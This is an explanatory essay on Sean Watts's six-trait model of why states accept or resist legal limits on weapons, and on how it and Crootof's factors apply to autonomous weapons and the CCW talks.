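# Sean Watts on Why Some Weapons Accept Legal Limits and Others Resist Them, and What This Implies for Autonomous Weapons

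## The question Watts asked and the law behind it

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how belligerents may fight, including which weapons they may use. States have renounced poison, biological weapons and lasers built to blind people, but they have rejected or disregarded limits on firearms, submarines and nuclear weapons. Sean Watts, an American law professor, set out to explain the difference. He then used his explanation to judge whether states would accept limits on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

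Watts took his epigraph from the American naval officer Alfred Mahan, who remarked at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 that people had always called new weapons barbarous but had eventually adopted them. The history Watts surveyed is more mixed. States quickly agreed to some limits and kept to them. Other limits failed despite long, well-funded campaigns, even where the weapon resembled one that states had already given up. States signed still others in peacetime, but these proved useless in war. Watts thought no existing theory explained these differences.

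Watts published *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) as a long article in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College. At the time, he taught at Creighton University in Nebraska and was a lieutenant colonel in the legal corps of the US Army Reserve; he later moved to the US Military Academy at West Point. The article reviews attempts to regulate thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to the nuclear bomb, and identifies six traits that help predict how states will react: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Watts then applied this model to a single technology in *Autonomous weapons* (2016).

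The second article appeared in the *Temple International and Comparative Law Journal*, in an issue that grew out of a one-day workshop at Temple University's law school in autumn 2015. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, co-sponsored the workshop. In *Autonomous Legal Reasoning* (2016), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, the workshop's host, Duncan Hollis, described the papers written for it as short and often provocative think-pieces. Watts sets out the theory itself in the 2015 article.

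### Principles that apply to every weapon

Watts began by observing that the law of war limits weapons in two ways, through general principles and through rules about particular weapons. The principles apply to all weapons, including those not yet invented. Watts called them a form of standing consent, because a state that has accepted them need not sign anything further for them to cover a new weapon. The International Court of Justice noted in 1996 that even nuclear weapons are not exempt from these principles for being new.

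In practice, each state applies the principles to its own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be illegal before they adopt it. The government that wants the weapon therefore also judges it, and the three principles that matter most for weapons leave it considerable discretion.

The principle of unnecessary suffering forbids injury beyond what a military purpose requires. It goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced small exploding projectiles. Almost no one disputes the principle, but its meaning is contested. A draft declaration of 1874 condemned weapons "calculated to cause" such suffering, which suggests that the designer's intention matters. The English text of the 1899 Hague rules used "of a nature to cause", which suggests that the weapon's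 effects matter. The English text of 1907 returned to "calculated", though the official French wording had stayed the same throughout.

In 1997 the ICRC tried to replace this argument with medical measurement. It proposed four criteria, any one of which would condemn a weapon, including a foreseeable death rate above 25 per cent in the field or 5 per cent in hospital. States objected that the data came from Red Cross hospitals, where most patients were civilians who had gone without the first aid that armies give their soldiers. By 2001 the ICRC had dropped the project. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but only those on an agreed list, which states had not drawn up when Watts wrote in 2015.

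The principle of discrimination, which many lawyers call distinction, requires attackers to tell combatants and military targets apart from civilians and their property. In the early 1970s, experts disagreed over whether the principle could prohibit a weapon itself or only particular uses of it. Additional Protocol I largely settled the question by defining an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or one whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. Military manuals give the German V-1 flying bomb, the Scud missile and biological weapons as examples.

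That test makes it hard to justify banning a weapon outright, because a weapon that soldiers can aim properly in some settings will usually pass. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) concludes that the principle limits when, where and how commanders may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on the systems that exist now or will exist soon.

The remaining principle, honour, forbids treachery. Its modern form is the ban on perfidy, such as killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. The principle applies more easily to conduct than to weapons. When experts discussed treacherous weapons in 1974, most preferred to condemn treacherous uses. Watts judged honour to be perhaps the vaguest principle of all.

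Lawyers sometimes also cite the Martens Clause, a passage from the 1899 Hague Convention that refers to "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience. If the clause were a legal standard in its own right, public revulsion might be enough to make a weapon unlawful. Watts thought the prevailing readings are probably weaker and treat the clause mainly as a reminder to belligerents that their other legal duties continue.

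This vagueness has helped the principles outlast several revolutions in weaponry, and it leaves governments discretion that they value. But each government decides for itself how much suffering is unnecessary, and Watts concluded that, outside the most obvious cases, it is exceptionally hard to predict whether states will agree that a weapon breaks a principle.

He nonetheless called the three principles the "primary indicators" of regulatory success because they settle the obvious cases. Fragments invisible to X-rays plainly cause needless suffering, biological weapons plainly cannot discriminate, and poison has offended fighters' sense of honour for most of recorded history. The six traits are useful for the weapons that most proposals concern, which are harder to judge by the principles.

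### Rules for particular weapons

Hollis (2016), in *Setting the Stage*, the opening essay of the Temple issue, explains why a rule differs in kind from a principle. A rule fixes the required behaviour in advance, so everyone can see what it requires once the facts are known. The ban on killing under a false flag of truce is an example. A principle only sets out considerations that a commander should bear in mind. Hollis places standards between the two. People can often apply a standard with confidence only after the event, as with the requirement that civilian harm not be excessive in relation to the military gain.

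A rule about a specific weapon removes most of the discretion that a general principle leaves to states. States negotiate such rules with much more care, and they must consent separately for each weapon or family of weapons, by treaty or through custom. Watts calls a weapon regulation-tolerant if its traits make states likely to accept such rules, and regulation-resistant if its traits make them likely to reject, ignore or later abandon them. The terms describe how governments tend to behave, not how cruel the weapon is.

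A legal limit can be a ban or something milder, and states may reject one for a weapon while accepting the other. For example, they would not ban incendiary weapons, but in 1980 they agreed not to drop them from aircraft on military targets within concentrations of civilians. Watts allowed for such mixed cases and said that the balance of a weapon's traits probably decides the outcome. He also conceded that politics, culture, religion, timing and even personalities can outweigh those traits. His model therefore describes tendencies, so a single surprising treaty would not refute it.

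### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States do much of their modern bargaining over weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which they concluded in 1980 after several years of expert meetings. All the rules on specific weapons are in protocols that the parties attach to the convention, each dealing with one kind of weapon or harm. Of the five protocols, one bans undetectable fragments and another bans blinding lasers. Two more restrict the use of mines and booby traps and of incendiary weapons, respectively, and the fifth deals with explosives left behind after fighting.

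The parties to the CCW can add a new protocol only by consensus. The practice goes back to a preparatory conference at Lucerne in 1974, whose rules excluded voting. When participants disagreed, the conference took note of their different opinions. The United States and several other governments would not have taken part on other terms. A single state can therefore block a protocol that every other party wants, and the threat of doing so gives it considerable influence over the wording. Even after the parties agree on a text, each state decides separately whether to join the protocol. By mid-2015, the protocol on undetectable fragments had 115 parties and the one on blinding lasers had 104.

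The political scientist Frank Sauer, who favours a ban on autonomous weapons, reported in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) that the CCW had a reputation as "a place where good ideas go to die a slow death". States that lose patience with it can write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties were total bans. The cluster munitions negotiators allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. China, India, Russia and the United States had joined neither treaty when Watts wrote. Campaigners therefore face an awkward choice between a forum where a military power can block the text and one it can stay away from.

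### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most discussions start with the definition of autonomous weapons in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human ...". The ICRC has used a similar definition, based on autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Neither has become an agreed legal definition.

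One difficulty is that the term "autonomous weapon" is so broad. Read literally, it might cover a landmine, which goes off under a footstep long after the soldier who laid it has gone. Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, excludes mines because they merely react and do not "undertake" to target anything. Missile defences are harder to exclude. Navies have long used the ship-mounted Phalanx gun to shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, therefore observes that on some readings autonomous weapons have been in service for decades.

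Sauer calls such defences automatic rather than autonomous. They are fixed in place or mounted on a ship or trailer, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat programmed actions within tight limits. The weapons that worry him would move through open and changing surroundings for long periods and attack a variety of targets. He admits the contrast is artificial, since autonomy comes in degrees.

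Another difficulty is the human role. Lawyers commonly distinguish between a human "in the loop", who controls the weapon as it operates, one "on the loop", who can stop it, and one "out of the loop", who can do neither. Anderson points out that a missile may arrive faster than a person can think, so the sailor supervising a ship's defences is on the loop only nominally. He counts some existing systems as fully autonomous in practice, and says nobody seriously disputes that they are legal in the settings they were designed for. He takes this as a reason to rely on ordinary weapons reviews. Supporters of new law can reply that we can learn little about attacking people in a town from shooting down a rocket.

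These questions stem from a disagreement about what a definition is for. Ettinger (2021) describes one camp that wants it to cover all autonomous systems, some of which may be unlawful, and another that wants it to cover only the problematic ones. The choice affects any prediction about a treaty. Under a narrow definition, diplomats in 2016 were discussing weapons that did not yet exist and could seek a pre-emptive ban, which is agreed before anyone uses the weapon. Under a broad definition, the same ban could have covered equipment that navies depend on.

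Governments understood this. *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 3*, the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's bulletin from the 2016 meeting, accused some states of trying to "define away" autonomous weapons by treating them as something that might never exist while pursuing the very same technology. The confusion remained in March 2026, when the political scientist Michael Horowitz complained in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody knows what people mean by "fully autonomous weapons".

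### The Geneva meetings of 2014 to 2016

CCW states discussed autonomous weapons at three informal meetings of experts in Geneva, held annually from 2014 to 2016, but did not negotiate a treaty there. Watts was writing during this period, and in 2015 he noted that the effort was at an early stage and that the United States had reacted with particular caution.

Much of the discussion was about "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Supporters wanted a legal duty to keep such control over every use of force. The American directive required only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Sauer objected that a government might decide that the appropriate level was sometimes none. Anderson thought the phrase was either redundant or harmful. If it went beyond existing law, he argued, it would require human control of targeting even where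 a machine would do less harm to civilians.

By October 2016, according to Sauer, fourteen countries had called for a pre-emptive ban. No government openly argued for building the weapons, and only Israel and the United States had said such weapons might bring benefits. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than sixty organisations, was pressing for a prohibition. The 123 parties were due to decide in December whether to replace the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

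Sauer thought governments could agree on a ban by consensus if they found the political will. He granted, however, that autonomy had more military value than blinding lasers and that civilian laboratories were developing much of the same technology. Watts, in his article of the same year, thought states were unlikely to accept either a pre-emptive ban or a meaningfully ratified set of specific limits in the immediate future.

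## Six traits that Watts drew from past weapons bans

The traits behind that forecast come from the closing part of the 2015 article, where Watts reviewed his thirteen weapons for features associated with a ban's success or failure. A campaign for a new treaty uses up a lot of money and political goodwill, and he wanted its backers to be able to judge their chances before they started.

### Effectiveness

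Watts thought effectiveness might be the most important trait. Armies acquire weapons to impose their will on an enemy, and he found that states had rarely given up a truly effective one for humanitarian reasons. A weapon can be effective in his sense because it reaches previously unreachable enemies or can win a war.

Incendiary weapons are Watts's main example of reach. A flamethrower can send burning fuel around corners and into bunkers and caves. Gas can also get into a bunker, but it costs more, acts more slowly, lingers on the ground and may blow back on the attacker. Burns cause terrible suffering, and in the early 1970s a significant number of governments wanted to ban incendiary weapons. But the 1980 protocol protects only civilians, so armies may still burn enemy soldiers. Watts attributes this largely to the weapons' reach.

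Watts extended the argument to the craft that carry weapons. At The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the declaration in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had joined the original, did not ratify the new one. The 1907 declaration is technically still in force but has never significantly restrained bombing. Lawyers focused instead on which targets aircraft may attack and how.

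Limits on submarines also failed. Rules agreed in 1936 required a submarine to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. No major naval power followed these rules in the Second World War. W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer whose history Watts relied on, thought the law may have been doomed from the start because submarines were so effective.

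Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of weapons that can win a war. The bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 ended the fighting or at least greatly shortened it. Strategists have long doubted that such bombs could win a war between two nuclear powers, but the governments that own them still value them, if only as a deterrent. By 2015 these governments had accepted no law-of-war rule specific to nuclear weapons. Watts expected any new weapon of comparable power to be just as hard to regulate.

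Watts uses gas as an example of the opposite. By one estimate, armies fired 66 million gas shells in the First World War and affected more than a million soldiers, but gas did not decide the war. In 1925 states agreed not to use it, although major powers reserved the right to stop complying if an enemy broke the rule. A comprehensive ban followed in 1993. Watts noticed that campaigners had learned from this and now publish studies arguing that the weapon they oppose has little military use, as the ICRC did for anti-personnel mines in 1996.

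### Novelty and deployment

A weapon's novelty has no consistent effect on whether states accept limits on it. States accepted early limits on aerial bombing, gas and biological weapons, but resisted early limits on submarines, nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. Watts thought that by 2015 most governments preferred to wait and see how a new technology turned out.

Watts looked for an explanation in military culture. The historian Robert O'Connell had argued that soldiers readily accept a weapon with a recognisable ancestor, such as the naval cruiser, which descends from the trireme. They are more inclined to suppress a weapon without one, as they were at first with submarines, gas and aircraft. Officers used to attend the conferences that wrote the law of war, and the other delegates deferred to them. Their role has since shrunk, but Watts expected their reactions to matter for as long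 as governments kept inviting them.

Deployment means how far states have bought a weapon, issued it to their forces and built it into their operations. States have been somewhat more willing to limit weapons they have not yet deployed. Few armies had gas shells when the Hague conference banned them in 1899, and few had biological weapons in 1925. No state had fielded a blinding laser by 1995. The US Army was developing at least ten laser weapons at the time, but most seem to have been meant to disable optical sensors, not to blind people.

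Armies that depend on a weapon resist a ban for a long time, though Watts called such weapons "by no means prohibition proof". These armies sometimes accept limits on how they use the weapon. The 1980 protocol on landmines, for example, caused little argument because its rules came largely from the way well-run armies already marked and recorded their minefields. A ban on landmines took until 1997, more than two decades after reformers began to press for new rules. The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, took until 2008. The states that had invested most heavily in these weapons stayed out of both bans.

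Watts called the link between non-deployment and regulation "tenuous". Governments are unlikely to field a weapon that plainly breaks the law of war, so that illegality may explain both why they have not fielded a weapon and why they are willing to ban it.

### Medical compatibility

Weapons tend to resist regulation when they cause wounds that military surgeons already know how to treat. Bullets, shell fragments and flechettes (small darts that a shell releases in large numbers) cause ordinary physical trauma. Campaigners have repeatedly tried to restrict them but have rarely achieved much.

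States are more willing to give up a weapon that makes wounds hard to treat by normal means. Surgeons can find metal fragments with X-rays, but they have to cut into the patient to look for glass ones, so the weapon goes on causing injury after the soldier has left the battlefield. The records show no significant disagreement over the 1980 ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect. States have also long prohibited barbed weapons, which are hard to remove.

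Watts admitted that this trait overlaps with the principle of unnecessary suffering and offered it as a refinement of that principle. He was less clear about its strength, crediting it with "impressive predictive value" but in the next sentence describing weapons that cause unusual wounds as only "marginally more tolerant of regulation". Incendiaries support the more cautious wording, because the burns they cause require intensive care and can kill long after the attack, but that was not enough to produce a ban.

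### Disruptiveness and notoriety

A disruptive weapon threatens an established military or social order. Powerful states have reason to outlaw such weapons and have often tried. Watts found that few, if any, of these attempts had worked, so he treated disruptiveness as an especially strong sign that a weapon will resist regulation.

The crossbow is the oldest example. It let a barely trained conscript kill an armoured knight. In 1139 a church council is widely supposed to have forbidden its use in war, although one commentary holds that the text was about betting on archery. If it was a ban, it failed, and the crossbow became the leading hand-held missile weapon in much of western Europe. Castle owners even began requiring their tenants to own one. English and French laws later reserved firearms for people above a certain income, but these also failed. In the twentieth century Britain led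 the campaign against submarines, partly to protect its surface fleet.

Poison does not fit this pattern. It was a favourite means of killing rulers, so it should have resisted regulation, but societies have condemned it since antiquity. Watts answered that poison disrupts politics through assassination and has little effect on open combat. The distinction is reasonable, but he introduced it to explain this exception and gave no second case to support it.

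Notoriety is public disgust at a weapon, and it makes limits more likely. Watts thought that revulsion at poison might be partly innate. Campaigners created much of the hostility to landmines through research and coordinated publicity. In 1992 a network of organisations formed to seek a ban, and five years later 122 states signed one. He concluded that patient lobbying can win limits even on a weapon that is highly effective and widely deployed.

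Cluster munitions became notorious in a similar way. In 2006 Israel fired as many as 4.6 million of the small bombs into southern Lebanon, and unexploded ones killed perhaps 265 civilians over the next three years. Many observers regard this as the turning point. Norway then led negotiations outside the CCW. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, emphasise that the participants allowed votes, committed to a shared goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline and included campaigners alongside governments. Public anger may have made the treaty possible, but supporters also needed a procedure that no opponent could block.

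Public opinion may have little effect without such a procedure, or when a weapon is sufficiently valuable. At the Washington naval conference of 1922, the American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraints on submarines and 4,000 against. The resulting treaty never came into force. Watts reported these figures in his history of the submarine but did not consider them when he discussed notoriety.

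### Six weapons compared

The table below applies the traits to six weapons. "For" means Watts treated the trait as making limits on that weapon more likely, and "against" means less likely. A blank means he gave no judgement.

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Novelty | Deployment | Medical compatibility | Disruptiveness | Notoriety | Outcome by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | | | | For | Against | For | Ancient ban, with occasional breaches |
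| Submarines | Against | Against | Against | | Against | | Special rules failed in wartime |
| Nuclear weapons | Against | Against | Against | | Against | | No specific law-of-war rule |
| Non-detectable fragments | For | | For | For | | | Ban in 1980 |
| Anti-personnel landmines | Against | | Against | Against | | For | Limits on use in 1980 and 1996; ban in 1997 without several major powers |
| Blinding lasers | For | Against | For | For | | | Ban in 1995 |

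The medical entry for landmines counts against limits because Watts named mines as a possible exception to his rule that weapons causing treatable wounds resist regulation. This is debatable, since mine injuries often require amputation and leave permanent disabilities.

Counting the entries gives the right result for every weapon except landmines. Three traits count against limits on mines and only one counts in favour, but 162 states had joined the ban by 2015. The count is more consistent with the decision of the major military powers to stay out. The traits may therefore be a better guide to how the governments that rely most on a weapon will act than to how many states will sign a treaty.

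The model's good fit with the other cases is weak evidence for it, because Watts derived the traits from those same cases. A proper test would require predictions about weapons he had not used to build the model.

The number of parties to a treaty also doesn't show how much it requires of them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a legal reference work, counted 116 parties in July 2024 to the protocol that limits incendiary weapons, which armies still use, and 110 to the protocol that bans blinding lasers, which armies never fielded.

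### Difficulties with the model

Watts used blinding lasers as an example of novelty, listing them among the new weapons that states were reluctant to regulate. He also used them as an example of deployment, presenting them as a success because states banned them before anyone had used them. The first example refers to the original CCW negotiations, when states rejected a Swedish proposal for a ban, and the second to 1995, when they accepted one. But an undeployed weapon is usually also new. If the 1995 talks had failed, the laser's novelty would have explained the failure as easily as its non-deployment explains the success.

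Explaining a weapons ban by the weapon's ineffectiveness risks circular reasoning, because the main evidence that the weapon was ineffective can be that states gave it up. When Watts explained the ban on biological weapons, he described them as offering too little military advantage to count as effective. Earlier in the same article, he wrote that they give attackers significant advantages, including surprise and the extreme difficulty of defending against them. Both descriptions may be defensible, since a weapon can be potent but useless to a commander who cannot control it. But a forecaster would have to decide which description mattered before knowing what states would do.

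Every attempt to regulate flechettes failed, but the United States still phased them out by the 1980s, probably because cluster munitions were more effective. If a treaty had restricted flechettes in those years, it would have looked like a humanitarian success.

Watts treated the outcome as depending on the balance of the traits but did not weight them, so a forecaster has to judge which ones matter most. In 1992, someone who put effectiveness first would have predicted that a landmine ban would fail, while someone impressed by the new campaign for a ban could have used the same list to predict that it would succeed.

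Watts's historical examples also support his concession that outside events can matter more than a weapon's traits. In the early 1930s Britain proposed a ban on incendiary weapons at the League of Nations disarmament conference. Every state there reportedly supported it, but the conference as a whole collapsed, and the ban failed with it. By the time governments returned to the subject in the 1970s, they had used incendiaries on a vast scale and would accept only limits. Politics helped in the case of chemical weapons, because many states had demanded inspections before they would go beyond the 1925 rule, and the easing of the Cold War made inspections feasible.

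He added that weapons also influence the law. Lawyers are quicker to ask how they can control a new technology than how it will affect existing rules. For example, after the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German naval chief Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rules on submarine warfare, but it did not punish him for those breaches.

### When to regulate

Novelty and deployment both change with time, so the model leaves open when campaigners should act. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. People can control a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive.

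The peace researcher Neil Renic proposed a solution to this problem in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog. He thought the best time to regulate a weapon is before it reaches the battlefield but when people expect a usable version soon, a period he called the "viability window". The threat is then real enough to persuade undecided governments, but armies do not yet depend on the weapon.

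His evidence was the blinding laser. For years governments dismissed it as science fiction, but their indifference faded by the mid-1990s, when manufacturers were preparing to sell lasers that could blind soldiers. This account also helps explain why the same weapon could resist regulation in one decade and accept it in another.

It is only one case, however, and other things changed as well. The United States had strongly opposed regulation until 1995. Negotiators also found wording that left armies free to use lasers for measuring distances and marking targets, which removed one of the main objections to the Swedish proposal. Renic himself called the laser an imperfect analogy for autonomous weapons, because permanent blindness arouses a horror that an ordinary wound from an autonomous weapon would not.

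There is also a case for acting earlier still, even if the first attempt is likely to fail, because a failed rule can give later negotiators something to build on. States banned gas shells in 1899, broke the ban in the First World War, and then wrote a broader rule in 1925 and a far more thorough treaty in 1993. When Britain objected to a ban on expanding bullets in 1899, the commission's chairman could reply that the wording resembled what Britain had accepted for exploding bullets in 1868. Britain joined the ban in 1907.

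Air warfare shows how long such a process can take. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules against bombing civilians to terrorise them, but no government adopted the text. The League of Nations still invoked it to condemn the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. States first agreed on general treaty rules for air attacks on land targets in 1977. The draft was useful to later lawyers, but it did not stop air forces from destroying cities in the intervening decades.

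Early rules do not always lead to better ones. Diplomats reused much the same submarine rules in 1922, 1930 and 1936, and Watts found that by 2015 submarines operated under few if any rules beyond those that apply to all weapons. He also reported that many lawyers consider the 1868 ban on exploding bullets obsolete. An early text seems to help most when later governments have their own reasons to return to it.

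Wan and colleagues want states to act before autonomous systems become so embedded in military doctrine that no government can accept restrictions on them. This agrees with what Watts found about deployment, but their study did not compare early regulation with late. It sorted 128 arms control agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, by the kind of oversight each provided. Nearly 40 per cent provided none. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of trust between rivals after the Cold War. If they are right, a weapon can be at the right stage of development for regulation when the governments concerned will not agree to inspections.

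## Applying the six factors to autonomous weapons, 2016 to 2022

Watts applied his traits to autonomous weapons, which he had not used to derive them. In the abstract of the 2016 article, he reported that these weapons showed signs of both tolerance and resistance. He thought the signs of resistance prevailed, though the only one he named there was uncertainty about whether the weapons would be effective. He therefore thought states were unlikely to agree "in the immediate future" to a pre-emptive ban or to a specific, meaningfully ratified regulation.

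This forecast does not rule out a political declaration, a treaty that few states join, or a ban adopted after armies have used the weapons. The abstract also does not specify how many years the immediate future covers or how many ratifications would be meaningful, so a critic and a defender could judge the forecast differently on the same facts.

### Why uncertainty would produce resistance

The emphasis on uncertainty is puzzling because it seems to conflict with the model in Watts's 2015 article. He wrote there that "minimally or questionably effective" weapons had often proved quite open to regulation. If doubts about a weapon's value make states willing to give it up, doubts about autonomous weapons should have counted in favour of a treaty.

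One possible explanation is that a weapon shown to be weak differs from one whose value is still unknown. This is an interpretation, since the abstract does not give the reasoning, but the 2015 article offers some support. Watts's main example was gas, which armies had tested on a huge scale before states renounced it. He expected similar tolerance of legal limits for weapons that "can be proved" to offer little advantage. Where no such proof existed, he found that governments preferred to wait and see. A government loses little by giving up a weapon it knows to be weak, but if it gives up an untested one, its rivals may later find that it wins wars.

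Other writers have made this argument directly. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, thought states were unlikely to prohibit autonomous weapons because nobody yet understood the range of possible uses. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, observed that states may be reluctant to give up a capability before they know its full military value.

The distinction does not fit every case. States banned gas shells in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had tested either weapon widely in battle. Crootof pointed out that the effects of blinding lasers were still fairly predictable. That leaves the gas ban as an exception, although it collapsed once armies found a use for gas.

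Military value may also be less uncertain than Watts supposed. Casey-Maslen (2021), in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, called a ban premature because nobody knew whether the weapons would protect civilians better or worse than existing ones. But he also expected a ban to fail because most major military powers were already determined to field the weapons. The uncertainty he describes is about humanitarian effects, and the governments in his account seem fairly confident that the weapons will be useful.

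If uncertainty is the main obstacle to a treaty, time will not necessarily make one easier to reach. Armies learn what a weapon is worth largely by fielding it. If it works, they begin to depend on it, which under Watts's model is another reason for them to resist regulation. Regulation would become easier only if the results were disappointing.

### The six traits one by one

In 2020, Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy, three law teachers at West Point, applied Watts's 2015 model to autonomous weapons trait by trait in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*. Like Watts, they concluded that attempts to regulate these weapons might well fail.

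They thought effectiveness counted against regulation. Experts expected autonomous weapons to react faster than people, operate for long periods without rest and confuse an enemy with random manoeuvres. The weapons could take over the most dangerous tasks and might save money, since each American serving in Afghanistan had cost roughly $850,000 a year. They could also work where communications were poor, in areas forces could not otherwise enter, and Watts counts such reach as part of effectiveness. The US government argued that more accurate targeting would reduce civilian casualties. Reeves and colleagues noted that this would also help militarily, because an army fighting insurgents needs the goodwill of local people.

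These were all predictions about a technology that Reeves and colleagues called speculative. They also expected resistance for a different reason than the one in Watts's abstract. Watts stressed that states did not know whether the weapons would be effective, while Reeves and colleagues stressed that they probably would be. If both are right, states will readily regulate only weapons that have already proved less effective than they hoped. Effectiveness would then count against a treaty on almost any promising new technology, so a forecaster could not use it to tell which of those technologies are more likely to be regulated.

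They could draw no clearer conclusion from novelty than Watts had, and they saw the slow talks in Geneva as another case of waiting to see. They did not ask whether soldiers would regard autonomous weapons as new. If O'Connell's theory of weapon ancestry is right, officers may accept a drone that chooses its own target as an improved missile.

Whether autonomous weapons had already been deployed depends on the definition. At least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could select targets under human supervision. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars, and a US Army programme called ATLAS aimed to let combat vehicles engage targets at least three times faster than crews could manually. Someone who counts these systems will conclude that armies have already deployed autonomous weapons and will resist a ban. Reeves and colleagues thought that no state had yet fielded fully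 autonomous weapons, which would make early regulation easier. They also expected governments to hide much of their development and to introduce autonomy gradually. If so, diplomats may not realise that deployment is about to begin until it already has.

Medical compatibility does not help campaigners. An autonomous weapon would probably fire ordinary munitions and cause wounds that military surgeons already know how to treat.

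Reeves and colleagues read disruptiveness differently from Watts. They cited Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever mastered artificial intelligence "will become ruler of the world". But if all the major powers built autonomous weapons, the balance between them might hardly change. Smaller states and armed groups could gain more. In 2017 the Islamic State group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. Reeves and colleagues thought fear of such groups might make governments more willing to regulate the sale and transfer of autonomous weapons.

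Watts, by contrast, called disruptiveness "an especially strong indicator of regulation resistance", because past attempts to suppress disruptive weapons had almost always failed. He was judging the results of regulation. The West Point analysis considers the motive for it, and only for a particular kind of rule, one that would keep a weapon from outsiders while letting the major powers use it. Those powers might well accept such a rule, but they would struggle to enforce it. The Islamic State, for example, built its armed drones from commercial technology and simple components.

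Of the six factors, notoriety most clearly supports regulation. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned Ipsos to survey people in 26 countries in November and December 2018. According to Reeves and colleagues, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons, 22 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were unsure. In the United States, 52 per cent opposed it.

They warned against relying on such figures, because a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz had found that opposition depends on the circumstances. Support for autonomous weapons rose when people understood that the weapons would protect American troops. A government would probably defend the weapons on those grounds, so polls about autonomous weapons in the abstract may overstate the opposition the government would face.

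Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions could also point to people those weapons had killed or maimed. Much of the public image of autonomous weapons came from films such as *The Terminator*. Crootof noted in 2015 that the autonomous systems she believed were already in service had caused no great outcry. Reeves and colleagues expected new pressure for legal limits if an army used the weapons unlawfully or an armed group acquired them.

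Of the six traits, two count against regulation, two may count in favour and two are unclear. This count by itself does not support their pessimistic conclusion, which makes sense only if effectiveness outweighs public opinion, or if other obstacles matter more than the traits. They described several such obstacles, including the disagreement over definitions and the opposition of the United States and Russia to any binding agreement.

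### How well the model fits autonomous weapons

Reeves and colleagues acknowledged that the model might not suit autonomous weapons, because most of Watts's cases were attempts to ban a weapon completely, and they thought any agreement on autonomous weapons would more likely set legal limits. This objection is only partly fair, since Watts also studied limits on use, such as those on incendiary weapons.

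In *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Lewis (2015) took the amended landmine protocol as the model for a framework to guide the use of autonomous weapons. He argued that these weapons did not raise wholly unique legal problems and that existing kinds of regulation could handle them.

The West Point authors also pointed out that Watts drew his examples from single weapons, whereas the term "autonomous weapons" may cover aircraft, missile defences and drones. This objection is more serious because the traits can differ greatly within the category. A ship's missile defence is effective, widely deployed and not notorious, so the model predicts strong resistance to a ban. A small drone that hunts people is more likely to cause public disgust, and in 2020 armies depended on it much less. Separate forecasts for these weapons would be more useful than a single forecast for both.

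Some proposals would regulate how armies decide to use force, whatever weapon they choose. Sauer explains in *Stepping back from the brink* that people commonly expect any new treaty to create a rule of this kind, a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. He grants that this duty and a ban on autonomous weapons could be seen as two aspects of the same thing, but he treats them as different approaches. Watts's traits describe weapons, so they offer little guidance on how states would respond to such a duty.

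### Crootof's eight factors

Crootof's model, published in 2015 while she was a doctoral candidate at Yale, covers the proposed rule as well as the weapon. She compared nine past targets of attempted bans, from the crossbow to the blinding laser, and identified eight factors that seem to make a ban more likely to succeed. She counted a ban as successful if states adopted it and used the weapon less as a result. The table summarises how she applied the factors to autonomous weapons.

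| Factor that favours a ban | Crootof's assessment of autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| The weapon causes unnecessary suffering | Little effect: a robot sentry's bullet wounds like a human sentry's |
| The weapon is inherently indiscriminate | Little effect: armies can aim and control existing systems |
| The weapon is ineffective | Against a ban: some systems are highly effective |
| Other means can achieve the same military aim | Against: many tasks have no good substitute |
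| The ban is clear and narrow | Against: future uses are unknown and breaches hard to detect |
| Earlier rules cover similar weapons | Little effect: no directly relevant rules exist |
| The public and campaign groups are engaged | For: a strong international campaign exists |
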